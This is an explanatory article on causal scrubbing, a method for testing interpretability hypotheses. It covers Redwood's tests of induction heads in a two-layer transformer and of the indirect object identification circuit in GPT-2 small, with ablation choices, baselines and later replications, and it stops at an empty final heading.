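# Causal scrubbing results on induction heads and indirect object identification

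## How causal scrubbing scores an explanation

Causal scrubbing tests explanations of how a neural network produces a particular behaviour. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published the method in December 2022. In a small two-layer language model, the standard account of induction heads (components that help a model continue a repeated passage) recovered 35% of the loss those heads account for. In indirect object identification, a model must choose the right one of two names. The published circuit for this task in the language model GPT-2 small recovered 50% of the model's preference for the right name, and 22% in a stricter version of the test that Alexandre Variengien also ran at Redwood.

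Both explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out what algorithm a network runs from its activations, the numbers its components output on a given input. A circuit here is a small part of the network that is supposed to account for one behaviour.

### The parts of a transformer

The models in these experiments are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or fragments of words). "Dursley", for example, becomes " D", "urs" and "ley". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how every component reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output back to it. A residual connection carries the total around each layer unchanged, so a late layer can still use the original embedding directly.

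An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It has three inputs, called the query, key and value. The head compares a query computed at the current position with a key computed at each position it can attend to. The better the match, the more it copies of that position's value.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can split any component's input into terms and follow each one separately. A path is one route that information takes from the input tokens through particular components to the output. For example, in a two-layer model, the query of a second-layer head depends on the embedding, through the residual connection, and on the outputs of the first-layer heads. An explanation can treat the direct route from the embedding as important and the others as irrelevant.

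Log loss measures how well the model predicts. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 85% gives a loss of about 0.16, 50% gives 0.69, and 100% gives zero.

### Swapping activations

Before 2022, researchers mostly checked their explanations case by case. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Redwood's full write-up by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, mentions a paper on induction heads that relied on six lines of evidence, which a reader had to weigh by judgement. Chan and colleagues wanted a test that anyone could derive mechanically from the explanation itself.

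Causal scrubbing requires the explanation to take a precise form. The researcher draws the model as a graph, with a node for each computation and an arrow wherever one feeds another. The researcher then draws a smaller graph of the computation that the model supposedly performs, and matches each of its nodes to a node in the larger graph. Anything in the model without a match counts as unimportant. The researcher may redraw the model first, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as the redrawn version gives the same output on every input in the dataset.

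Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the post that introduced the method, illustrates it with a toy model. Each input is three numbers with a true or false label. Three activations, A, B and C, feed a fourth, D, from which the model predicts the label. The hypothesis is that A encodes whether the first number exceeds 3, B whether the second does, and D whether at least one of them does. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number are irrelevant.

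The input (5, 6, 7) has the label "true". The first number also exceeds 3 in the input (8, 0, 4), so if the hypothesis is right, A's activation from (8, 0, 4) should work equally well in place of the original. B's activation from (8, 0, 4) should not, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. D's activation can come from (8, 0, 4), since at least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3 in both inputs. C's activation can come from any input.

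The algorithm makes all these swaps in one run, working backwards from the output:

1. For D, it draws a random input that agrees with (5, 6, 7) on whether either of the first two numbers exceeds 3. Say it draws (8, 0, 4), which now becomes the reference for everything that feeds D.
2. For A, it draws an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about the first number, say (6, 1, 9). For B, it draws one that agrees about the second number, say (2, 3, 5). For C, it draws anything, say (1, 7, 2).
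3. Within A, it keeps only the first number of (6, 1, 9) and takes the other two from a further random input. It treats B in the same way, keeping only the second number of (2, 3, 5).
4. The model computes its prediction from this patchwork, and the experimenter measures the loss against the label of the original (5, 6, 7).

B now carries the signal for a small second number, although the second number was originally 6. Under the hypothesis this makes no difference, because only the combined answer in D matters. The experimenter repeats the procedure for many starting inputs, and the average loss is the scrubbed loss. If the hypothesis is accurate, the scrubbed loss should be close to the original loss.

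Most circuit tests ablate (disable or replace) the connections outside the circuit and leave those inside it alone. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later defended the method's complexity in a comment on Redwood Research's post. He said the aim was a single number for the whole explanation, and he did not see how to get one without applying every intervention at once.

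More detailed explanations permit more swaps and tend to score lower. Redwood tested a three-claim explanation of a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Two versions with two of the claims each recovered 88% and 84% of the model's performance. The version with all three, which combined as many as 51 different inputs in one run, recovered 72%.

The hypotheses in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood's companion post, were simpler than the one in the toy example. They specified which paths matter but not what the activations encode. The experimenters therefore ran the important paths on the real text and all other paths on one different text chosen at random.

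### Why Redwood resampled

Replacing an activation with the one from another, randomly chosen input is a resampling ablation. Two older methods are simpler. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs. To see how they differ, write a component's activation on input x as

a(x) = μ + δ(x),

where μ is the average and δ(x) is the deviation from it on this input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to show that zero ablation removes both terms while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Resampling gives μ + δ(x′), where x′ is the other input. The component still varies as it normally does, but its variation no longer has anything to do with the current prompt.

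That matches the claim Redwood wanted to test. Redwood calls a component unimportant if its activations carry no information relevant to the task, even though the model may still depend on those activations being of the usual kind. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* gives three ways in which zero and mean ablation fail to test this claim.

One problem with replacing a component's activations with their average or with zero is that this can put the network in a state it never normally reaches. If the activations lie on a ring, their average is in the empty middle. Zero is no safer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of how consistent circuits are, calls it an arbitrary value that there is no reason to regard as neutral.

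Mean ablation can also change measured performance by accident. Suppose a model predicts a quantity, and replacing an irrelevant component's output with its average happens to raise the predictions. The ablation then hurts performance on data where the model usually guesses too high, which makes the component look useful, but improves performance on data where the model usually guesses too low.

Redwood also objects that both methods remove variation the model may depend on. The appendix describes a hypothetical model that normally uses modules M1 and M2 but has learned to fall back on M3 whenever M2 is switched off. A model can learn such backups if its training method switches parts off at random. Zero-ablating M2 activates M3, so performance barely drops and M2 looks unimportant. Resampling keeps M2 active but with the wrong content, so performance falls.

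Resampling is often a harsher test than mean ablation. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how models label sentences after seeing a few labelled examples in the prompt. They kept their circuit intact and ablated the other heads. When the labels were ordinary words, the circuit's margin in favour of the correct label was 0.5 to 0.9 nats (units of natural logarithm) lower under resampling than under mean ablation. When the labels were symbols, it was no lower. They explain that the replacement prompt has the other label as its answer half the time, so any evidence about the answer in the remaining heads then favours the wrong label. The lower margin fairly counts against an explanation that claims those heads carry no such evidence.

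The choice of ablation method matters in GPT-2 small too. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads on the indirect object task by the effect of ablating each one alone. This ranking scored 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with mean ablation. Scores from mean ablation and causal scrubbing are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same circuit.

### Loss recovered and its baselines

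Redwood reports most results as a percentage of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The baseline is the loss of a deliberately damaged model. A hypothesis scores 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged and 0% if scrubbing raises it to the baseline. The score is negative if the scrubbed model's loss is higher than the baseline, and above 100% if it is lower than the original model's loss. *Causal Scrubbing* warns in its appendix that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and treats it as an aid for comparing losses.

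A false hypothesis can even get a very high score. In one of the appendix's examples, a model has to guess the last bit of a hash, a scrambled number that it cannot compute. It guesses in easy rounds and answers "I don't know" in hard rounds, where a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20. The false hypothesis is that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. Scrubbing replaces half the hard inputs with easy ones on which the model guessed the hard input's correct answer. The scrubbed model is therefore right in half the hard rounds and answers "I don't know" in the rest, so it outperforms the real model.

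The baseline varies between experiments. The appendix defines it as the loss after shuffling the correct labels among the examples. This is worse than the loss from guessing cautiously with no information, because the model's confident predictions are scored against other examples' labels. In the appendix, this is the baseline for both of Redwood's applied studies, but *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* uses a much milder one, in which only the induction heads run on another text. The indirect object percentages are shares of the logit difference (the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong name) and don't involve loss.

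| Experiment | What 0% means | What 100% means |
|---|---|---|
| Parentheses classifier | Loss with randomly permuted labels | Original loss, 0.0003 |
| Induction heads | Loss with only the induction heads resampled, 0.213 | Original loss, 0.160 |
| Indirect object identification | No average preference for either name | Original logit difference |

The choice of baseline can change the percentages greatly. In the induction study, the gap between the baseline and original losses is 0.053, and a recovery of 35% corresponds to a scrubbed loss of about 0.194. If the baseline were instead shuffled labels, with a loss of, say, 5 on the same text, that scrubbed loss would count as 99.3% recovered, and resampling the induction heads entirely would still score 98.9%. The study's narrower baseline is more informative for a hypothesis about induction heads because it leaves out everything the rest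 of the model does. But because baselines differ between studies, 35% for induction, 72% for parentheses and 50% for indirect objects are on three different scales and can't be used to rank the explanations.

### When averages hide errors

The formula compares the mean loss before scrubbing with the mean loss after, so an improvement on one prompt can offset a deterioration on another. Suppose the original model has losses of 0.2 and 0.6 on two prompts, and scrubbing changes them to 0.6 and 0.2. The mean is 0.4 both times, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, whatever the baseline. Averaging the absolute change on each prompt instead gives 0.4. This average is never smaller than the absolute change in the mean, so cancellation can only make scrubbing look less damaging than it was.

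Redwood preferred the plain average because part of what a model does on any single prompt may be random interference, and a measure that compares prompts one by one would require explaining that interference too. Under such a measure, even a randomly initialised network, which does nothing interesting, would need explaining.

A reader of the appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* suggested comparing the scrubbed model's outputs with the original ones, which would catch many of these cases. Someone replied that cancellation can also happen inside the model. If a model computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), a hypothesis with a single sin(x) reproduces every output but misses two of the three components.

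Scheurer and colleagues (2023) looked for such false positives in synthetic graphs, small hand-built programs whose correct explanation they knew. The method did well on their first test, a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. They tried all 24 orders as hypotheses, and the hypotheses that got more of the computation wrong had a higher scrubbed loss.

In other cases the score was misleading. In one, the input was two bits, and the correct label was 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. The program instead returned the first bit, so it was wrong half the time. Scheurer and colleagues tested the false hypothesis that it returned the second bit. Scrubbing kept the second bit and randomised the first, so the output became random and was also wrong half the time. The false hypothesis scored 100% because the average error was 0.5 both before and after scrubbing.

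They found the same thing in a program that did much better than chance. It added up a list of numbers, the last of which was always 1 or −1, and then wrongly added 2 to the total. The false hypothesis was that the last number did not matter. Randomising that number reduced the error from 2 to 0 in a quarter of cases, raised it to 4 in another quarter and left it unchanged in the rest, so the average stayed at 2. This could not happen in a program that made no mistakes, because there would be no errors to reduce. Scheurer and colleagues therefore advise particular caution with models that perform poorly on the task, and recommend looking at the loss recovered on individual examples instead of the average.

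## Tests of induction heads in a two-layer model

An induction head is an attention head that, when a token recurs, attends to what followed it earlier and predicts a repeat. If "Mr. Dursley" has already appeared in a text, an induction head helps the model complete "Mrs. Durs" with "ley". Redwood tested the standard account of how these heads work in a small model with two layers of eight attention heads each. It has none of the feed-forward blocks that most transformers place between attention layers.

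### The model and the test text

Redwood numbered the heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so 1.5 is the sixth head in the second layer. The researchers picked out the relevant heads by looking at where each one attended. On the text "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", heads 1.5 and 1.6 attended from a repeated token to the token that had followed it earlier. Redwood treated head 0.0 as the previous-token head because it mostly attended to the token before the current one, though it sometimes attended to the current token or to the marker at the start of the text.

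The test text came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Redwood measured the loss only on predictions right after certain tokens, and chose these tokens by comparing two simple predictors. The first used only how often each token follows the current one in general. The second started from the same frequencies, then raised the probability of a continuation each time it had followed the current token earlier in the text, and lowered it each time something else had. Redwood chose a token if the second predictor did better after it on average. It did not check whether induction helped in any particular passage. When Redwood ran the same experiments on all tokens, the hypotheses recovered less of the loss.

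Resampling only the two induction heads raised the loss on the selected predictions from 0.160 to 0.213, and Redwood reports its percentages as shares of that difference. Redwood kept each prompt's partner text the same across experiments, which made the scores easier to compare.

### The naive hypothesis

In the standard account, induction uses a previous-token head and an induction head. Suppose a passage mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". At the first mention, the previous-token head copies information about "urs" to the position of "ley". At the second "urs", the induction head forms a query from the current token, and this query matches the key at "ley" because of the copied information. The induction head then attends to "ley" and copies it, so the model predicts "ley" as the next token.

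Redwood turned this into one claim about each input of the induction heads and tested the claims separately. The first claim was that the query depends only on the embedding of the current token. To test it, they computed the queries with first-layer outputs from the other text, so the only real information came through the residual connection. This recovered 51% of the loss. The same test for the value, which should depend only on the embedding of the token being copied, recovered 90%.

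Redwood tested a strict version of the claim that the key depends only on the previous-token head. The head could pass on real information only from the immediately preceding position, and the strength of its attention came from the other text. This recovered 79%.

With all three restrictions applied at once, the score was 35%. Redwood had described the experiment to some of the researchers behind the original paper on induction heads and asked them to guess the result, and their guesses were roughly right.

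Multiplying the three separate scores gives 36%, almost exactly the joint score. Redwood did not report these products, but they are also within about one percentage point of the joint score in every later version of the hypothesis. Each faulty claim seems to remove a fixed share of the score the others leave, so the low joint score can be explained without an additional failure that appears only when the claims are tested together. The query claim lowered the score most. If it had been perfect and the other two claims unchanged, the product would have been about 71%.

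### Five repairs

Redwood then used the scrubbed scores to look for information that the naive hypothesis had wrongly excluded. The last column below is the product of the three separate scores.

| Version | Query | Key | Value | All three | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive hypothesis | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| 1. Average first-layer attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| 2. Last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
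| 3. Four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| 4. Same-token heads treated as attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| 5. Typical and atypical previous-token behaviour | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

The first repair dealt with first-layer heads that attend partly to their own position. Such a head adds a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream, in much the same way on every text, and the induction heads can learn to use this copy along with the original embedding. Redwood therefore kept what all the first-layer heads would copy from the real current token or, for the key, from the real preceding token. The heads' attention patterns still came from the other text. This let the induction heads use how strongly each first-layer head usually attends to a position, but not how its attention varies with the passage. This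 change alone raised the joint score from 35% to 62%.

In the second repair, queries and keys could use the current position and the two before it. Redwood thought this might help for two reasons. Induction heads might respond more strongly when two tokens match, as " D" and "urs" both do in the Dursley example. They might also attend more readily to some tokens than to others, regardless of what preceded those tokens. The score rose to 76%, and three positions were the smallest window that captured nearly all of the gain. But the experiment restored the information needed for both explanations at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from longer matches.

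Some of the remaining loss came from first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. In one passage, head 0.2 attended from the last " Democratic" to all the earlier ones. In the first layer this has the same effect as attending to the current position, because identical tokens have identical embeddings. But the copies are in different positions in different texts, so an attention pattern from another text points to the wrong tokens. In the third repair, Redwood left three such heads (0.1, 0.2 and 0.5) and the previous-token head intact when computing queries and keys. The joint score reached 91%, the highest of all. However, we learn little from this version about what the four heads do, because it lets through everything they compute.

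In the fourth repair, Redwood made a more specific claim about the three same-token heads. The researchers split each head's output into two terms: the output the head would have if it attended only to the current token, and the difference between that and its actual output. When computing the queries, they took the first term from the real text and the second from the other text. The query score fell only from 98% to 97%, so treating these heads as if they attended only to the current token is a good approximation. The researchers again treated the keys as they had in the second repair, and the joint score fell to 86%.

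The fifth repair dealt with cases where the previous-token head attends to other tokens. In "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, the head attends from "ve" back to "I". At a full stop it attends to the current token more than usual. Redwood wrote a short rule that labels a position atypical if it follows "a", "an" or part of certain quotation marks, or if the current token is a full stop or "to". Each position's replacement attention pattern then came from a text where that position had the same label. This raised the joint score to 89%. Redwood's commentary describes a rise in the key score from 94% to 97%, but the results it lists are 91% and 94%. The rule is crude, as Redwood acknowledged, because it treats attention two tokens back and attention to the current token as the same kind of exception.

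### A re-test with path patching

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, examined the same model again at Redwood. Path patching is a simpler special case of causal scrubbing, in which a hypothesis only says which paths matter. They used all tokens in the first 300 positions of 100,000 texts, and measured the absolute change in loss on each token:

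proportion explained = 1 − (mean absolute change under the hypothesis) / (mean absolute change with the induction heads resampled)

Their initial hypothesis explained 28.2%. Tested separately, the value claim scored 64.1%, the query claim 48.7% and the key claim about 53%. The key claim scored much lower than in 2022, even though it was looser and let the previous-token head use the current token and any earlier one. The drop therefore can't be explained by a stricter hypothesis.

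Part of the explanation is that improvements no longer cancel deteriorations, as they can in a plain average. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found such an improvement in an article that mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the original model predicts "Folk" by induction. The patched model is worse at induction, so it has a lower loss on "Jazz". This lower loss improves the hypothesis's score under a plain average but worsens it under the absolute measure.

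They then made three refinements:

- **Copies made by first-layer heads.** Adding these paths, much as in Redwood's first repair, raised the total to 48.6%. The value score rose to 86.2% and the query score to 72.6%, but the key score only reached 55.8%.
- **Longer matches.** The query could now use the last three tokens, and the key could use the three tokens before the one to be copied. The total rose to 55.2%. Three was the shortest window that performed well.
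- **Parroting.** Head 1.5 also seemed to attend to words that tend to recur in a text, such as names, whether or not the preceding tokens matched. Letting its key depend on the token to be copied raised the total to 73.5%.

In the second repair of 2022, Redwood's window for the key covered the token to be copied and the two before it, so it combined a longer match with the information needed for parroting. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added the two separately, the longer match gained 6.6 points and the parroting path 18.3. The 14-point gain in 2022 may therefore be partly due to parroting, although parroting probably matters less on tokens chosen for induction.

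The choice of tokens also helps explain the lower scores. Before adding parroting, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their hypothesis on tokens selected the same way as in 2022. The mean absolute change was 0.219, compared with 0.907 when they resampled the induction heads, so the hypothesis explained about 76%. On less common tokens that had already appeared in the text, it explained about 46%. These figures are best used to compare the two groups, because the paper gives two baselines for all tokens, 0.702 and 0.432, and neither is consistent with the reported 55.2%.

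The product rule from the 2022 scores fails here. For the initial hypothesis, the separate scores multiply to about 17%, but the actual score is 28.2%. After the first refinement, they multiply to 35%, but the actual score is 48.6%. The rule may hold only for average losses on the selected tokens.

### Two definitions of an induction head

The results above concern a mechanism in one small model, but researchers also use the term "induction head" for any head that behaves in a certain way. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay informed by six months of research at Redwood, separates the two definitions. The mechanistic one, from Elhage and colleagues (2021), describes how a previous-token head and an induction head work together in a two-layer model. The behavioural one, from Olsson and colleagues (2022), uses two scores measured on repeated sequences of random tokens, one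 for how much a head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and one for how much the head's output favours that token.

A head can score highly on both without using the two-head mechanism. Random sequences also remove most of the cues in ordinary text, so a head that normally does something more elaborate may perform only induction on them because nothing else works. The essay warns against using the mechanism to explain high-scoring heads in large models, since the explanation is already incomplete for a two-layer model.

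The two-head circuit can carry out induction, but in the model that Redwood tested, the induction heads performed much worse when they had to rely on that circuit alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still calls the circuit sufficient for induction in the small model, though it adds that larger models are more complex.

### How induction heads match in other models

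Later work supports the idea that induction heads can match more than one token. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences in which the next symbol depended on the previous two. The first layer learned to copy both symbols forward, and the second compared them with the current pair. In their account, an earlier position receives attention in proportion to

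exp(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂),

where m₁ is 1 if the most recent symbol matches and 0 if it does not, m₂ is the same for the symbol before it, and β₁ and β₂ are learned weights. Partial matches thus get some attention and full matches get more. When pairs with the same final symbol tended to have similar continuations, the models gave that symbol the greater weight. This is the closest parallel to Redwood's model, and it shows that two layers are enough for longer matching. But the training data rewarded exactly that, so it can't settle what a model trained on web text does.

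*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) found that some induction heads in GPT-2 small specialise in long matches and others in short ones. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured how match length affected attention across all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B as it read passages from novels. A token that followed a one-token match received 1.71 times the usual attention for its distance, compared with 3.80 times after a two-token match and 4.6 times after a match of three or more tokens. These results fit the three-token window well and suggest that the second token matters more than the third. Oskin did not ablate any heads, so the results are evidence only about where heads attend.

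Oskin also found cases that no window of recent tokens would explain. He compared 16 heads that copy from earlier occurrences of the current word with a rule that picks the occurrence with the longest match. When the heads were right and the rule was wrong, the occurrence they copied from usually shared no preceding token with the current passage, but it often came from the same scene or concerned the same person. Choosing cases where the rule fails favors those with little overlap, but they still show that these heads use content as well as exact repetition.

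*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) provides causal evidence that induction heads use context. The researchers gave several language models sequences built from the same random tokens in different orders, so the right continuation of a token depended on which ordering it was in. Induction heads in later layers learned to attend to continuations from the right ordering. The researchers then ablated a head in Qwen2.5-1.5B that attends to the previous token. The induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right ordering.

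This supports a role for wider context, but the mechanism is probably different from the one in Redwood's model. The ablated head is deep in the network, where the preceding position may already hold information about tokens further back. Redwood's previous-token head is in the first layer and reads only embeddings, so information about earlier tokens has to come from other first-layer heads. *Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025) also reports that heads within one layer of the same Qwen model differ in which repeat they attend to most. Some attend most to the latest, some to the first, and some to all of them about equally.

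Other researchers have found heads that copy or match something more abstract than tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy the meanings of whole words. They found that ablating the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b quickly destroyed the ability to copy nonsense, while ablating the meaning-copying heads destroyed translation. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that continue patterns of abstract variables and reports that they are distinct from standard induction heads. Neither result bears on the three-token window, which concerns how a head finds the place to copy from.

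*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that question in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It splits queries and keys into features, patterns of activation that represent recognisable properties. One prompt mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended in "Aunt Mary". Two matches contributed independently to the prediction "Sue". One linked "Mary" to the token after "Mary", as in the standard account, and the other linked two features for the name of an aunt or uncle. The second match depends on the earlier word "Aunt", so it partly substitutes for a two-token match without comparing the tokens directly. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally", removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key stopped the model from repeating "Sally", and it predicted generic names for aunts instead.

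*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that early induction heads in the same model often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. The paper did not test how many preceding tokens the looser heads use. One of them attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the two words rhyme. This head was loose only in where it attended, and it copied as literally as an ordinary induction head. Redwood's scores differed in a similar way, with the value reaching 97% after a single repair while the query and key needed several more.

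## Tests of the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, plus the feed-forward blocks (MLPs) that Redwood's two-layer model lacked. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small chooses a name to complete prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject and appears twice.

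The researchers generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The right name's probability averaged 49%.

### How the circuit finds "Mary"

The circuit consists of 26 heads in seven classes, and each head counts as part of it only at a particular position in the sentence. Together, the heads are supposed to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

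Three duplicate-token heads detect the repetition directly, by attending from the second "John" to the first. Other heads detect it in two steps. Two previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went". At the second "John", four induction heads use this information to find "went". An induction head would normally predict "went" as the next word, but here its output indicates where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the output does this.

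Four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) carry the result to the end of the prompt. They attend from the final "to" to the second "John", and their output changes the queries of the name-mover heads so that these attend less to "John". The output contains two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position. To separate them, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. The resulting logit difference was roughly

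2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each variable is 1 if the signal is the original one and −1 if it points to the other name. An unrelated name counts as 0. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself.

Three name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name-mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to, which may help the model avoid overconfidence. The researchers found the last class, eight backup name-mover heads, by accident. When they ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated.

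### The 87% faithfulness score

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it and left the MLPs alone. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 3.10, which gives a faithfulness score of 87%.

In an early version of this test, the team mistakenly averaged each head's activations over prompts from the task itself. Every such prompt repeats a name, so the averages still carried the information that some name occurs twice, though not which one. Ablating the duplicate-token and induction heads therefore had little effect, even though these heads detect the repetition. In the published test, the team averaged over prompts with three different names, separately for each template to preserve information about grammar.

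A circuit can have a high faithfulness score and still be incomplete. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model to see whether the two still behaved alike. The two behaved alike when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But a search for the sets that made them differ most found gaps in logit difference of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference.

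### Two causal scrubbing experiments

Variengien published his causal scrubbing results in a comment under the forum post that introduced the circuit. He used the setup from Redwood's induction experiments, with replacement prompts that had the same template but a random subject and indirect object.

Unlike the three-name prompts, these replacements still contained a repeated name. Variengien does not say whether the names stayed in the same order. If they did, the scrubbed paths would still have carried the correct position signal, and his scores would be somewhat too favorable.

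Experiment 1 tested the paper's claim, which concerned only attention heads. It let every MLP on the circuit's paths use the real prompt. Only the 26 attention heads in the circuit could also use it, and only through the queries, keys, values and positions shown in the published diagram. The logit difference was 1.854, or 50% of the original, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points across prompts.

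The freedom of the MLPs in this experiment was a large concession. Wang and colleagues had found that the model could not do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer. In Experiment 2, the heads inside the circuit could pass information to each other only directly. Variengien allowed the following routes into the circuit:

- **Name movers:** their keys and values could use the first layer's MLP at "Mary" and at the first "John", along with every path from the embeddings to that MLP.
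- **S-inhibition heads:** their queries at the final word could use any path from the embeddings, through any heads and MLPs.
- **Duplicate-token heads:** any path could feed their queries at the second "John", and their keys and values at "Mary" and the first "John".
- **Induction heads:** any path could feed their queries at the second "John".
- **Previous-token heads:** any path could feed their values at "Mary" and the first "John".

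In Experiment 2, the logit difference fell to 0.831, or 22% of the original, with a standard deviation of 64 percentage points. This experiment let more heads feed information into the circuit than Experiment 1 did, so the extra drop comes from the MLP paths it closed.

Variengien used 100 prompts. If they are independent, the standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by √100, or about 6 points in each experiment. This gives 95% intervals of roughly 39–61% and 9–35%, both well below the faithfulness score. The true uncertainty may be larger because the prompts share templates.

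The results for individual prompts are much less certain. If the logit differences are roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed model preferred the wrong name on about one prompt in five in Experiment 1 and more than one in three in Experiment 2. The intact model did so on fewer than one in a hundred. The intact model's logit difference also varied, with a standard deviation of about 30% of the mean. Variengien did not know why, but suspected that different names trigger different structures inside the model.

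Variengien gives 2.127 as the standard deviation of the raw logit difference in both experiments, but the figure for Experiment 2 is probably a copying error. If 1.854 is 50% of the original logit difference, the original was about 3.7, and 2.127 is 57% of that, which fits Experiment 1. The standard deviation of 64 points in Experiment 2 would correspond to about 2.4.

### Why the score fell from 87% to 50%

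Variengien gave two reasons for the gap between the faithfulness score and Experiment 1: resampling does more damage than mean ablation in this task, and causal scrubbing selects paths, while the faithfulness test selects whole heads. In the faithfulness test, for example, every later head can receive the induction heads' real output at the second "John", so the name movers can receive it directly. In the diagram, this information reaches the name movers only through the S-inhibition heads, so causal scrubbing resamples the output sent along the direct path.

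He concluded that the explanation was not as good as he had believed from the faithfulness score, but that the result was not low enough to strongly question the paper's claims. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how the model does the task. He thought that many more paths matter, but that nobody had a concise way to describe them.

Later work supports Variengien's first reason. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the same 26 heads with several kinds of ablation and no restriction on paths. The circuit scored 95.6% under mean ablation and 64.4% under resampling from three-name prompts. It scored 90.6% when they replaced the other heads' outputs with constants trained to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the original. Their 0% is the score of an empty circuit, so their scale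 differs slightly from Variengien's. Still, switching from mean ablation to resampling alone lowered the score by 31 points, compared with the 37-point gap he wanted to explain.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, suggest why the type of ablation matters so much. They describe an ablation by how much of a component's signal it leaves. A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal from a matching prompt with the opposite answer. They mainly studied true-or-false questions in four larger models. There, the contribution of a later component usually changed in a straight line with the dose:

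contribution = own + γ × dose,

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the ablated component. If γ is negative, the later component is a counterweight, which opposes the signal even in the intact model. When an ablation removes the signal, this opposition disappears, and the component seems to step in as a replacement. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

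This differs from the original account, in which the backup name movers take over only after the main ones fail. It also means that the dose can vary from prompt to prompt, and that mean ablation and resampling can give different scores for the same circuit because they deliver different doses.

The evidence for Variengien's second reason is more mixed. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, used an automated search of GPT-2 small to find whole paths that affect the answer. They recovered 97.5% of the published circuit's components but only 47.6% of its connections. They attribute the lower figure to the very large number of possible connections. Even so, their results match the published circuit much better on which heads matter than on how they connect, and causal scrubbing tests connections strictly.

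In an earlier study, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) got a higher score when they ablated all connections outside the circuit instead of all heads outside it, even though this test is stricter. The median was well above 100% with mean ablation at the circuit's specified positions. Selecting connections therefore does not always lower the score. They did not test whole paths, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and no one has measured how much of Variengien's gap comes from selecting paths.

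### What the circuit leaves out

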